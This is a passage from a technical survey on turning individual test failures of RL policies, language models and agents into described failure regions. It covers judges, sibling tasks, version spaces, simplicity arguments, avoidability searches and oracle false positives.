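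*Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) reports that combining the helpful rules raised the average reward in all 11 environments. In one driving task, the rules raised it from 48 to 194, while training the policy for twice as long raised it only to 74. The paper also describes feeding the rules back into training.

A "weakness" here is a loss of reward. Pac-Man loses only a little time by walking into a wall, so the resulting region may contain nothing unsafe. A tester could apply the same idea to a seed failure, for example by checking whether a car that turns too late for an obstacle on its left also does so for one on its right. The tester has to run the mirrored cases before adding them to the region, because a symmetry of the task guarantees only that the correct action is mirrored. The network may make the mistake on one side only, and LEGIBLE works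 because networks often fail to learn such symmetries.

### What each method assumes about shape

Finitely many tests fit infinitely many regions, so every method has to assume something about the shape of the failing set.

| Method | Assumed shape | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Jodat and colleagues | a few boxes, drawn over chosen variables or sums | curved or slanted boundaries with no matching variable |
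| Map of Munshi and colleagues | cells that one prompt can represent | cells in which some prompts fail and others don't |
| Profiles in *Beyond Infraction Scores* | a change of behaviour along one factor | boundaries that move when other factors change |
| Phases of Chen and colleagues | one point in each run after which success is unlikely | runs that undo an earlier step, such as dropping a grasped block |
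| Test selection of Lin and colleagues | solid blocks, often near the hardest tasks | isolated failures |
| LEGIBLE | copies of a known pattern under a symmetry | mistakes that the network makes on one side only |

More tests can't correct a wrong assumption about a region's shape. In the braking car example, the region of avoidable crashes has a curved edge. The best single box that contains only avoidable crashes therefore covers 53% of them, and the best pair of boxes covers 70%. Adding the spare stopping distance, d − v²/10, as a variable would let a single rule cover them all.

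No choice of variables is likely to help generalize an isolated failure. Any region large enough to have a readable description would consist mostly of safe situations, so the tester may have to record the failure as a single case and keep it as a test for later versions of the policy.

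## Describing the failures of language models and agents in words

Prompts and tasks have no axes that a tester could use to draw a box, and they do not follow the strict rules that let DDSET replace parts of a program's input. Researchers therefore describe most regions of language model failure in sentences.

### Boxes around sentences

A tester could first try turning the text into numbers with an *embedding*. This function, usually a neural network, maps each sentence to a list of numbers, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester could then draw a box around a failing prompt's list and use the proof methods for networks.

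Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied such boxes for a classifier that has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. They wanted to prove that the classifier is right everywhere in a box. Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof about infinitely many points may cover only a few sentences or none. Smaller boxes were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. A box of failures would have the same problems.

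A box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding puts both in one box, proving that the classifier treats them alike proves that it gets one of them wrong. Casadio and colleagues got better results by generating variants of a sentence and drawing the box around those. But an embedding can't be converted back into sentences, so people still can't tell which sentences a box contains.

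### Sentences and judges

A sentence is readable, but it defines a region only once someone or something decides which situations it fits. If c is the sentence and J is a judge that compares it with a situation x, the region is

R = {x : J(c, x) = yes}

The judge may be a person or a language model. It has a different job from the oracle, which decides whether a run failed.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of definition to find weaknesses in language models. It labels each benchmark problem with the required skill, groups similar skills into a tree and looks for branches where the model scores badly. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 49.1% of the problems that involved "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles", compared with 75.1% of those about combinations and arrangements. The trigonometry description would have a precision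 of about 51% if used to define a region of failures, because the model failed on about 51% of the problems it covers.

The region that a sentence describes depends on the judge that decides which tasks fit it. Suppose a model fails 36 of 100 tasks. With one judge, a sentence fits 40 of the tasks, including 30 failures, so its precision is 75% and its coverage is 83%. With a more lenient judge, the same sentence fits 60 tasks, including 33 failures, so its precision falls to 55% and its coverage rises to 92%. Because precision depends on the judge, a tester who reports it also has to report the judge's model and instructions.

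Judges agree much better about whether an answer is wrong than about why. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.93 for whether an answer was right, but independent raters did not reproduce the original labels for why individual answers had failed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four language models looked for the step at which an agent went wrong, and all four chose the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Related models tended to agree with each other, so a second judge from the same family adds less assurance than it seems to.

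Some kinds of error are easier to label than others. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two model judges on 600 outputs. The judges agreed on 90.3% of the outputs labelled as having no failure, but on none of those labelled as having one early error that spread through the later steps. Two people using the same categories agreed with a kappa of 0.906, so the categories were probably clear enough.

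A low kappa can also be misleading when an error is rare. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), which labels the mistakes agents make with tools, kappa for unnecessary tool use was only 0.23, although the raters agreed 95% of the time.

Examples can help clarify what a sentence means. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) starts with one-sentence explanations of agents' failures and merges them into 16 categories. Each category has a short definition and several example failures, so that people and a model judge can apply the same standard.

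A sentence can *describe* failures that someone has already collected or *predict* new ones. It describes them well if a judge finds that it fits them, and it predicts well if it has high precision on new situations. To predict failures, a judge must be able to apply the sentence before the agent runs. "The task requires a saved report" meets this condition, but it may also fit thousands of tasks that the agent completes successfully.

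### Descriptions from groups of wrong answers

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, write descriptions from a language model's wrong answers to factual, reasoning and programming questions. Their search starts from benchmark questions, and a second model writes new ones, using web search and Python to work out the correct answers. It alternates between looking for new topics and writing variants of earlier questions, and it favours questions whose variants have often produced errors. The method then turns the wrong answers into descriptions:

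1. A model writes an account of how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. The method embeds this account together with the question. If it embedded only the question, it would tend to group failures by topic, even when the model had made different mistakes.
2. A clustering program finds dense groups of failures and leaves out those without close neighbours.
3. The method selects a few failures from the centre of each group and some from its edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly.
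4. A model reads the central failures and the pairs, then writes a description of the group.

The correct answers in step 3, like safe runs near the car's boundary, are meant to rule out descriptions that are too broad. A rule learner can reject any rule that includes a safe run, but in this method the model only reads the correct answers, and no later step checks that its description excludes them.

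One of the resulting descriptions is of a database design error. The tested model created a separate table for authors but also stored the author's name with each book, so the two could conflict. The description attributes the error to copying common designs without checking the rules that prevent such conflicts.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 search steps on each of five benchmarks. The models got 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of the questions from AutoDetect, an earlier method. Because the search seeks out questions that the model is likely to get wrong, these rates measure how well the search finds failures, not how precise any description is.

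The method also found more groups than the original benchmarks did, for example 19 instead of 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the clustering left 32% to 51% of failures outside every group across five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure. The grouping also depended on the program's settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of settings on average, depending on the model.

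Five annotators rated the descriptions at 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness. When shown four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit the collected failures. Huang and colleagues did not write new questions from the finished descriptions and count the wrong answers, so it is unknown how well the descriptions predict new failures.

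Some recorded failures may also come from mistakes in the reference answers. The annotators accepted 93.6% of these answers. GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29%, so if the other 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, they would account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

### Testing an explanation on sibling tasks

An explanation of one failed run may sound convincing and still be wrong. *ProbeAgent* tests explanations by giving the same agent new tasks. An *agent* here is a language model plus a *harness*, the program that manages the model's context and determines when a run ends. The paper uses "failure" for each error diagnosed in an unsuccessful run, so one run can contain several failures.

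1. Starting from a benchmark task that the agent fails, a model builds a new test with a working environment and a checker. A reference solution must pass and doing nothing must fail. The same model, in a separate session, then reviews the test for shortcuts, missing instructions and similar defects.
2. The agent attempts the test. If it fails, a model reads the run and names the error, the stage at which it happened, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have avoided it.
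3. The builder writes three *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet and never saved its report, a sibling might ask for a database query whose result must be saved in another format.
4. The same agent attempts each sibling three times. A model judges whether the original error has recurred, ignoring failures with other causes.

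A sibling counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any of its attempts, and the label depends on the number of recurrences. The search tested 119 of the 239 explanations within its budget.

| Siblings tested | Siblings in which the error recurs | Label | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least three | at least two thirds | agent behaviour | 20 |
| at least three | some, but fewer than two thirds | weak | 26 |
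| at least three | none | task-specific | 48 |
| fewer than three | any number | unverified | 25 |

For 51% of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, the error did not recur on any sibling. This tests prediction, because the agent had not attempted the siblings when the model wrote the explanation. A tester who had turned every plausible explanation into a region would have included many triggers that don't reliably cause the error.

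Reviewing the tests matters because a broken test can make a competent agent look faulty. In 1,451 rounds of building, the reference and do-nothing runs exposed 349 bad tests, and the review rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common defect was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. A manual check of 20 finished environments still found one with a wrong expected answer, and six with either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format.

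### How easily an error earns the label

The rule for "agent behaviour" is generous. Suppose an error recurs in 30% of attempts, independently each time. The chance that it appears at least once in three attempts at a sibling is

s = 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The chance that at least two of three siblings count is then

3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 0.73

An error that is absent from 70% of attempts therefore gets the label about 73% of the time. The same calculation for other rates gives:

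| Attempts in which the error recurs | Agent behaviour | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| 30% | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |

If all 94 errors recurred in only 10% of attempts, about 17 would be labelled agent behaviour, close to the 20 the experiment found. About 36 would be labelled task-specific, fewer than the actual 48, so the errors probably differ in how often they recur. But the label isn't enough to identify the persistent ones.

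The label "task-specific" also doesn't rule out recurrence, since nine attempts without the error are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a recurrence rate of up to 28%. DDSET's rule that a single pass blocks widening is too strict for an agent that behaves randomly, but requiring only one recurrence in three attempts is too lenient for a region that is supposed to have high precision.

A stricter rule, which would need no extra runs, would count a sibling only when the error appeared in at least two of its three attempts. An error with a 30% rate would then be labelled agent behaviour 12% of the time instead of 73%, while an error with an 80% rate would still get the label 97% of the time. Reporting the share of attempts in which the error recurred would be more informative than any label.

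The siblings also can't show that the trigger matters, because all of them contain it. An agent that often skips the last step of any task would repeat the error on siblings that require a saved report, and the tester might wrongly conclude that saving files is the problem. *TRUE* (2026), which studies errors in language models' reasoning, uses a more informative comparison. It adds the suspected cause to problems the model solved and removes it from problems the model failed. A tester could do the same for an agent by running matched tasks with and without the trigger and comparing how often the error occurs.

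### Grouping the errors of agents

*ProbeAgent* also groups failures from different tasks and agents. It embeds each explanation, links those that are very similar and uses a model to judge many of the doubtful pairs. Chains of links can join failures that have little in common, so the method splits any group whose members aren't clearly more similar to each other than to the failures outside it. In a test on 961 failures, leaving out this splitting step reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, and one of the 23 contained 650 failures.

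A model then writes a description of each group. The method accepts it only if a judge finds that it fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. This is stricter than ProbeLLM's method, which doesn't check its finished descriptions. But the contrasting examples here are other failures, whereas ProbeLLM's are correct answers. A description can therefore distinguish "never saves the file" from "tries to save the file and fails" without indicating which tasks the agent completes.

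The full experiment used 22 configurations of 15 models and seven harnesses. It collected 1,244 failures in 347 generated environments and sorted them into 565 groups, 536 of which received an accepted description. These descriptions are much more specific than ordinary categories. For example, in the set of 961 failures, a fixed category called "incomplete" held 264 failures from 163 groups. Some of those agents had planned an action but not carried it out, while others had kept researching until the run ended.

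Much of this detail comes from describing cases one at a time. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure, and only 27 contain failures from more than one configuration. Evidence from sibling tests exists for 161 groups, and 33 are labelled agent behaviour. The environments all came from 14 benchmark tasks, so they were less varied than their number suggests. In a subset of 16 configurations, five of these tasks produced about 94% of the groups.

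Two people checked the descriptions against 30 failures that the method had not used to write them. For each failure, they judged whether the assigned description and a similar one from another group fit, without knowing which was which. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. With only 30 failures, the true acceptance rate for assigned descriptions could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%.

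Every case was already a failure, so these figures only measure how well a description separates one kind of failure from others. A description can still pick out many wrong failures when similar errors are common. Suppose that for every failure that belongs to a description, there are five similar ones that don't. If the description fits 90% of the failures that belong and 16.7% of the similar ones, nearly half of the failures it picks out will be the wrong kind.

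A larger test withheld a quarter of the 1,244 failures before grouping. GPT-5.6-sol assigned each withheld failure to one of the finished descriptions, then separately compared it with a member of the chosen group. The two judgements agreed in 88.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than the human test because the same model made both judgements and had also written the explanations and descriptions.

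The 88.5% agreement also excludes withheld failures that matched no description. It could be about the same even if only 100 of the 311 withheld failures had matched one. The withheld failures came from the same searches as the rest, and some may even have come from the same runs. The test is therefore still a test of description, because it measures how consistently the method sorts more failures of the kind it has already seen.

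### Predicting failures from a sentence

The most direct way to test whether a description predicts failures is to write new inputs from it and count how many fail. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) did this for CLIP, a network that many image generators use to encode text. The researchers looked for pairs of sentences that mean different things but CLIP encodes almost identically, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". They gave GPT-4 150 pairs at a time and had it describe the failures the pairs had in common, such as CLIP ignoring negation or words for quantity.

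GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs from each description. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the new pairs were failures, and for seven, at least three quarters were. When GPT-4 guessed CLIP's weaknesses without seeing any failures, it found only two of the 14, and an average of 29.3% of the pairs written from its descriptions were failures. Seeing the failures therefore gave GPT-4 information that it could not easily have guessed.

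These success rates estimate precision only for pairs that GPT-4 writes. GPT-4 was told to write pairs that a model with the described weakness might confuse, so ordinary sentences that contain a negation may cause failures less often. A fairer test would use one program to collect ordinary inputs, have a judge select those that fit the description, and only then run the system on them.

Zeng and colleagues split each benchmark at random, wrote descriptions of failures from one part and had a model decide which problems in the other part fitted them. Performance was lower on these problems than on those selected using descriptions from two rival methods. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict failures on new problems from the same benchmark, but not that they do so on problems from elsewhere.

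Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues measured coverage using invented results for an imaginary model with known weaknesses. EvalTree usually recovered these weaknesses better than the other methods did, but natural weaknesses may be harder to find.

They also found that one apparent weakness came from the oracle. On Chatbot Arena, where the oracle is people voting for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of tasks about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. The description predicted where GPT-4 would lose votes, but it did not identify a failure that GPT-4's developers would want to correct.

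Predicting which tasks a new model will fail is easier when other models have already attempted them. *FailureScope* (2026) predicts the results of a left-out model from those of models with similar patterns of failure. On average over 17 models, a task the model failed had a 0.84 chance of getting a higher predicted risk than one it passed. Guessing would give 0.5, and individual models ranged from 0.51 to 1.00. *FailureScope* also includes 1,203 new tasks that GPT-5.4 wrote to target the groups of failures. That count shows how many usable tasks the descriptions can produce, but measuring precision would require running a model on them and counting the failures.

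ProbeLLM and *ProbeAgent* both use tasks with checkable outcomes, and most of the failures they collect are wrong answers or unfinished work. Harmful replies often have no reference answer to be checked against, so a model has to serve as the oracle as well as judge what fits the sentence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such oracles with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell to nearly chance when the attack or the tested model changed. A tester who uses one to measure a region's precision needs people to check a sample of its verdicts inside that region, because its accuracy there may differ from its accuracy elsewhere.

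## Spurious generalizations

If an oracle misjudges replies, the tester's region may describe the oracle's mistakes instead of the policy's. A generalization can also go wrong when the seed failure was real and the description fits it. In a spurious generalization, the run usually did take place, but the tester drew the wrong conclusion from it. This differs from a spurious counterexample in abstraction refinement, which is an unsafe path that the abstraction wrongly allows and no real run follows.

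| Error | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The region contains passing cases | run new situations from inside it | split the region |
| The description uses a feature that merely accompanied the cause | change one feature at a time | describe the feature that matters |
| The failures come from invalid inputs | check validity separately from the verdict | label them as invalid |
| The failures were unavoidable | ask whether any policy could have stayed safe | label them as unavoidable |
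| The oracle was wrong | have people re-judge a sample | correct the verdicts and rebuild the region |
| The region reflects where the search looked | repeat with another kind of search | widen the region or claim less for it |

A region can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, every start in "v above 20" ends in a crash, so sampling inside the region reveals no problem with it, even though 63% of those crashes would have happened under any policy. Most of the tests also rely on the oracle, so it makes sense to recheck some of its verdicts before putting much effort into the other tests.

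### Passing cases inside the region

Suppose the tester proposes the region "d at least 40, v from 15 to 30" for the braking car. The car stops in time from a third of these starts, so 30 new tests will almost certainly include some passes. The tester then looks for a cut that separates the passes from the crashes. A cut at 70 m is useless, because two thirds of the starts on each side of it crash. A cut at 22.5 m/s works better, because every start above it crashes and only the region below it needs further splitting.

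Cuts can also look good by luck. If 20 tests include five passes, an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is true of half of all situations has a 1 in 16 chance of putting all five passes on the same side, which leaves only failures on the other. A tester who tries 40 such features has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does this, and a set of prompts has far more than 40 features. New tests on the side with only failures will soon expose the mistake.

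### Two rules for three crashes

Suppose the tester has three crashes, from starts at 70 m and 25 m/s, 80 m and 24 m/s, and 90 m and 27 m/s. All three fit both "v above 20" and "d at least 70". By area, two thirds of the starts from 70 m or further are slow enough to stop, so the distance rule has a precision of only 33%, but the tester cannot tell this from the three crashes alone.

To separate the rules, the tester takes one crash and changes one feature at a time.

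| Start | Fits "v above 20" | Fits "d at least 70" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m, 24 m/s | yes | yes | crash |
| 80 m, 15 m/s | no | yes | stops |
| 60 m, 24 m/s | yes | no | crash |

The passing test at 80 m and 15 m/s refutes the claim that every start from 70 m or further fails, but not the combined rule "v above 20 and d at least 70", which covers only crashes. The crash at 60 m and 24 m/s shows that that rule is too narrow. The car needed 57.6 m to stop, so this crash was avoidable.

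Recorded driving may never contain the cases needed to tell the two rules apart. If cars exceed 20 m/s only on open roads, where obstacles come into view at 70 m or more, and always drive more slowly on winding roads with shorter views, both rules sort every recorded run the same way. More recordings from the same roads would not help. Telling the rules apart requires testing a slow car on the open road or a fast one on the winding road, at least in a simulator.

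Changing one feature at a time is also limited, because the result holds only near the failure where the tester starts. For the crash at 30 m and 18 m/s, moving the obstacle back to 70 m prevents the crash, so distance matters there. The sibling tasks used for language-model agents all keep the suspected trigger, so they don't test whether removing it prevents the failure.

### All the rules that remain

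More than one rule will fit the failures, however many the tester collects. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a way to track every rule that still fits the examples, and discusses its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy. The *version space* is the set of all rules, in a chosen language, that include every positive example and exclude every negative one. For the car, the positive examples are crashes and the negative ones are passed tests.

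This set is usually too large to list, so the program stores only its two edges. Mitchell's lecture slides for a later textbook explain that one edge holds the most specific rules that fit, the other holds the most general, and every other rule that fits lies between them. A new crash widens the specific rules just enough to include it and eliminates any general rule that leaves it out. A new pass narrows the general rules just enough to exclude it and eliminates any specific rule that includes it.

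Suppose the language contains only boxes whose limits are whole numbers of metres and metres per second.

| Evidence so far | Most specific box | Most general box | Boxes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three crashes | d 70 to 90, v 24 to 27 | everything | 78,100 |
| and a pass at 80 m, 15 m/s | the same | v above 15 | 28,116 |
| and a pass at 80 m, 19 m/s | the same | v above 19 | 15,620 |
| and a crash at 30 m, 21 m/s | d 30 to 90, v 21 to 27 | v above 19 | 2,728 |

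Only a pass can eliminate the rule "every start crashes", so a tester who saves only the failures loses the evidence needed to reject it. The table also helps in choosing the next test. All the remaining boxes give the same prediction for a start inside the most specific box or outside the most general one, so the informative tests are those in between.

The method assumes that some rule in the language is right and that every verdict is correct. The first assumption fails for the car because the region where it crashes has a curved edge at short distances, so with enough tests there, no box would fit. The second matters because a single wrong verdict can rule out every box. If the oracle wrongly reported a pass at 80 m and 25 m/s, which lies inside the most specific box, that error would eliminate all 2,728 boxes.

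### Goodman's riddle

A richer language makes the problem worse, because it adds rules that fit the same evidence. The best-known example is Nelson Goodman's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. In the example, every emerald examined before some time t is green. A thing is *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. The emeralds examined before t are therefore all grue as well as green. They support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

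Goodman argued that whether "grue" or "green" is defined by reference to a time depends on which words a language treats as basic. *Bleen* means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" by reference to a time, as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The form of the words therefore doesn't show which of them a person should use for predictions.

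Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". This explains the choice but doesn't prove that future emeralds will be green.

A grue-like rule for the car's crashes is "faster than 20 m/s if tested before New Year, slower than 20 m/s if first tested afterwards". It fits every crash so far. The tester can reject it because the network's weights don't change at New Year, a fact known from how the system works rather than from the crashes. For a system that receives updates, a rule with a date in it may be correct, as with Waymo's cars and the August 2025 release.

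Entrenchment is also a less reliable guide when generalizing about networks than about emeralds. "Speed" and "distance" are entrenched among engineers, but a policy that takes camera images as input may respond to a pattern of pixels that has no name. A region defined by speed and distance would then fit the recorded failures only because the pattern happened to occur at those speeds and distances.

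### What a preference for simple rules can justify

Preferring the simplest rule that fits would not have helped with the three crashes. "v above 20" and "d at least 70" are equally simple, since each puts one limit on one variable, and "every start crashes" is simpler than both.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the mathematics of machine learning does justify a preference for simplicity, but only in whole classes of rules, not in single rules. The measure of a class is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations that its rules can sort into failures and passes in every possible way. Rules of the form "v above s" have a VC dimension of 1. They can include or exclude any single speed, but no such rule includes the slower of two speeds and excludes the faster. Boxes over two variables have a VC dimension of 4.

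A class with a low VC dimension can fit fewer patterns by accident, so a good fit means more. Sterkenburg (2026), in a second paper titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the size of the effect. Suppose the tester draws m situations independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every rule in the class on these tests is within

c × √((D − ln δ) / m)

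of its error on new situations, where D is the VC dimension and c is a constant. "Error" here counts both the safe situations that a rule includes and the failures that it leaves out. For 95% confidence, D − ln δ is about 4 for speed limits and 7 for boxes, so boxes need 75% more tests for the same guarantee.

The second paper uses this to justify choosing a simpler rule even when it fits the tests slightly worse. The learner adds a penalty of this form to each rule's error on the tests and picks the rule with the lowest total. If c is 1 and the learner gives both classes equal weight, then after 50 tests it picks a box over the best speed limit only if the box's error is at least about 9 percentage points lower. After 5,000 tests, the difference needs to be only 0.9 points.

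None of this shows that the true unsafe region is simple. The guarantee compares rules only within the chosen class, and the best rule in a simple class may be bad. For example, no single box can cover much more than half of the car's avoidable crashes without including other starts. The guarantee also requires independent samples from one distribution. A search that steers towards failures doesn't produce such samples, so the argument doesn't apply to most collections of seed failures.

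The simplicity of a single rule depends on how one writes it down. Sterkenburg gives the example of sine waves, which have only one adjustable number, the frequency, but can separate arbitrarily large sets of results, whatever those results are. Such a rule would count as very simple if simplicity were measured by the number of adjustable numbers in the formula. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the related point that researchers studying modern networks may call a mathematical property, such as smoothness, "simplicity" and then treat a preference for it as a general principle of good reasoning. That preference is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and the choice of language is part of it.

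Once the description of a region is fixed, the tester can bound its precision by running new tests inside the region, and this bound is equally valid for simple and complicated rules. The tester still needs assumptions about situations that the tests don't sample. For those situations, a known mechanism, such as the physics of braking, is a better reason to trust a rule than its brevity.

### Invalid inputs

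A test generator can produce situations that could never occur, such as an obstacle that overlaps the car at the start. The oracle correctly reports a crash, so only a separate check of the input can detect that the situation is impossible. Ideally, this check should happen before anyone sees the verdict, because reviewers who know the result may be tempted to call an embarrassing failure invalid while keeping similar tests that passed.

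Removing invalid tests only when they fail also understates a region's precision. Suppose 80 of 100 tests in a region fail, and that 30 of the failures and 10 of the passes used invalid inputs. Removing all the invalid tests leaves 50 failures in 60 tests, a precision of 83%. Removing only the invalid failures leaves 50 in 70, or 71%.

Validity is sometimes a matter of judgement. An autopilot that fails to climb with the aircraft's nose down and almost no throttle is one such case, because a pilot could really give it those inputs.

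### Could any policy have stayed safe?

For the braking car, a formula separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. For most policies, someone has to search for a safe alternative. An easy first step is to try other existing policies, because if even one stays safe, the failure was avoidable. Reference solutions to agents' test tasks can show the same thing. Even if every available policy fails, a safe one may still exist.

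Jain and colleagues built a complete procedure for policies with a formal model of their task:

1. *Fuzzing*, which here means partly random testing, looks for unsafe runs. The program follows the policy from a random start. Where chance allows several outcomes, it favours those whose variables are closest to meeting the unsafe condition. If several are equally close, it looks further ahead.
2. For the states along an unsafe run, another program searches for a policy that would stay safe whatever chance does. If it finds one, the failure from that state was avoidable.
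3. The program works backwards along the run to find the fault, the decision that gave up a safe way forward.

If the failure was avoidable, the run must contain at least one fault, because it begins in a state with a safe way forward and ends in one without. It can contain several, because after a fault the system may return by chance to a state with a safe way forward, and the policy may then commit another.

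The experiments used networks that had learned tasks such as balancing a pole, following a car and driving a truck along a line without passing either end. Each of five versions of the fuzzer ran 1,000 times per task. In tasks with chance events, the guided versions found many more unsafe runs than random sampling, except in block stacking, where no version found any. The versions with unlimited lookahead had the clearest advantage but were by far the slowest. Since guided fuzzing picks the outcomes of chance events as an opponent would, the number of unsafe runs it finds doesn't show how often such runs would happen in use.

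The best search for a safe alternative was TarjanSafe, which uses Robert Tarjan's method for finding loops. It tries an action, checks every possible outcome, and backs up to try another action if any outcome is unsafe. A policy that circles forever through safe states counts as safe. TarjanSafe settled almost all states in a fraction of a second, and it found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, nearly always exactly one. The other 14% may include runs that no policy could have kept safe from the start and runs that TarjanSafe could not settle within its limits.

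Jain and colleagues also tried searching only for policies that depart from the tested one at most once or twice in a run. A failure that one changed decision would prevent is easy to understand and perhaps to repair. But this search missed a considerable share of the avoidable failures and was no faster at confirming them, partly because many safe policies depend on loops, and a changed decision inside a loop recurs indefinitely.

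The restricted search could miss a safe alternative for the braking car even without loops. If the policy decides every 0.1 seconds, each decision to brake reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s. A car that starts at 70 m and 25 m/s has to slow to 20 m/s before the policy takes over at 40 m, which requires changing about ten decisions. A search limited to two changes would find no safe alternative, and a tester might wrongly record the crash as unavoidable.

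### Faster searches for a safe alternative

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, show that TarjanSafe is extremely slow on some tasks. It can mark the states in a loop as safe only after finishing the whole loop, and until then it may explore a state again each time it arrives by a different path. They construct a task with d layers that has 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths. With 30 layers, it has 62 states and more than a billion paths.

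An older method avoids this by working backwards from the unsafe states. The program marks a state as hopeless when every available action has at least one outcome that it has already marked. Its running time is proportional to the number of possible steps, but it must first list the unsafe states, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. On these tasks it ran out of memory, even with a compact way of storing sets of states.

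Schmalz and Jain's algorithm, iPI, starts with a policy and follows it forwards. When it reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and changes the last decision that led there. If a state has no safe action left, the algorithm marks that state as hopeless too. It repeats this until it either follows a policy without meeting a marked state or marks the starting state. Each unsuccessful round marks at least one new state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states.

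On the earlier tasks, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast, and iPI settled almost every state within a second, including in tasks with up to 80 integer variables. They differed on a new task based on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies past fixed obstacles. The bird moves up or down, sometimes also moves forward at random, and returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right one. A safe policy therefore has to keep flying forever, and the time TarjanSafe needed to prove that one exists grew exponentially with the size of the task. For states with no safe policy, the two algorithms were equally fast, because both can stop before they have explored every path.

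These results are strong evidence that deciding whether a failure was avoidable can take little computation for tasks with a written model. The answer still depends on what counts as an alternative policy. The search lets the alternative policy see the complete state, so a failure may count as avoidable even though no policy with the car's actual sensors could have prevented it. The search also ignores the task's goal, so a crash counts as avoidable even if the car could have stayed safe only by never setting off.

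### Labels instead of deletions

The worst-case definition can also err in the other direction and excuse too many failures, because it calls a state hopeless if no policy can guarantee safety from it. Suppose every policy has at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident from some state. If the tested policy crashes from that state half the time, its crashes count as unavoidable, and deleting them would hide a serious defect. A tester who knows the probabilities should compare the policy's failure rate with the lowest rate any policy could achieve.

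An unavoidable crash can still be more or less severe. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, needs 62.5 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. If it brakes at once, it hits at 5 m/s. The tested policy does not brake until it is 40 m away, and hits at 15 m/s. A filter that keeps only avoidable crashes discards this case, although the policy's late braking triples the impact speed.

A hopeless state can also be the result of an earlier fault. The car that starts at 70 m and 25 m/s reaches 60 m after 0.4 seconds, still at 25 m/s. The policy is at fault in that run, but not in a run that starts at 60 m and 25 m/s, so fault analysis has to cover whole runs.

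Invalid inputs also need care because they can occur in practice. A failed sensor may report a distance that the specification rules out, and an attacker can send text that no ordinary user would write. The system may need a safeguard against the resulting failures even if the policy is not at fault.

So the tester should keep these failures and label each one as valid or invalid, and as avoidable, unavoidable or undecided. An engineer who wants to correct the policy's decisions can then select the valid and avoidable failures, while someone designing an emergency stop can use all of them. The "undecided" label is needed because a search that runs out of time does not show that no safe policy exists.

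### Wrong verdicts

When failures are rare, even a small false-positive rate in the oracle can make most of the reported failures false. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail, and the oracle detects all of them but also reports failures in 5% of the safe runs. It will report 100 real failures and 495 false ones, so 83% of the seeds will be false.

A region can look excellent even if the oracle was wrong to report its seeds as failures. For example, if the oracle reports a failure whenever a reply mentions weapons, the region "questions about the history of warfare" will seem to have very high precision. Any number of new tests with the same oracle will repeat the error, so detecting it requires a different judge.

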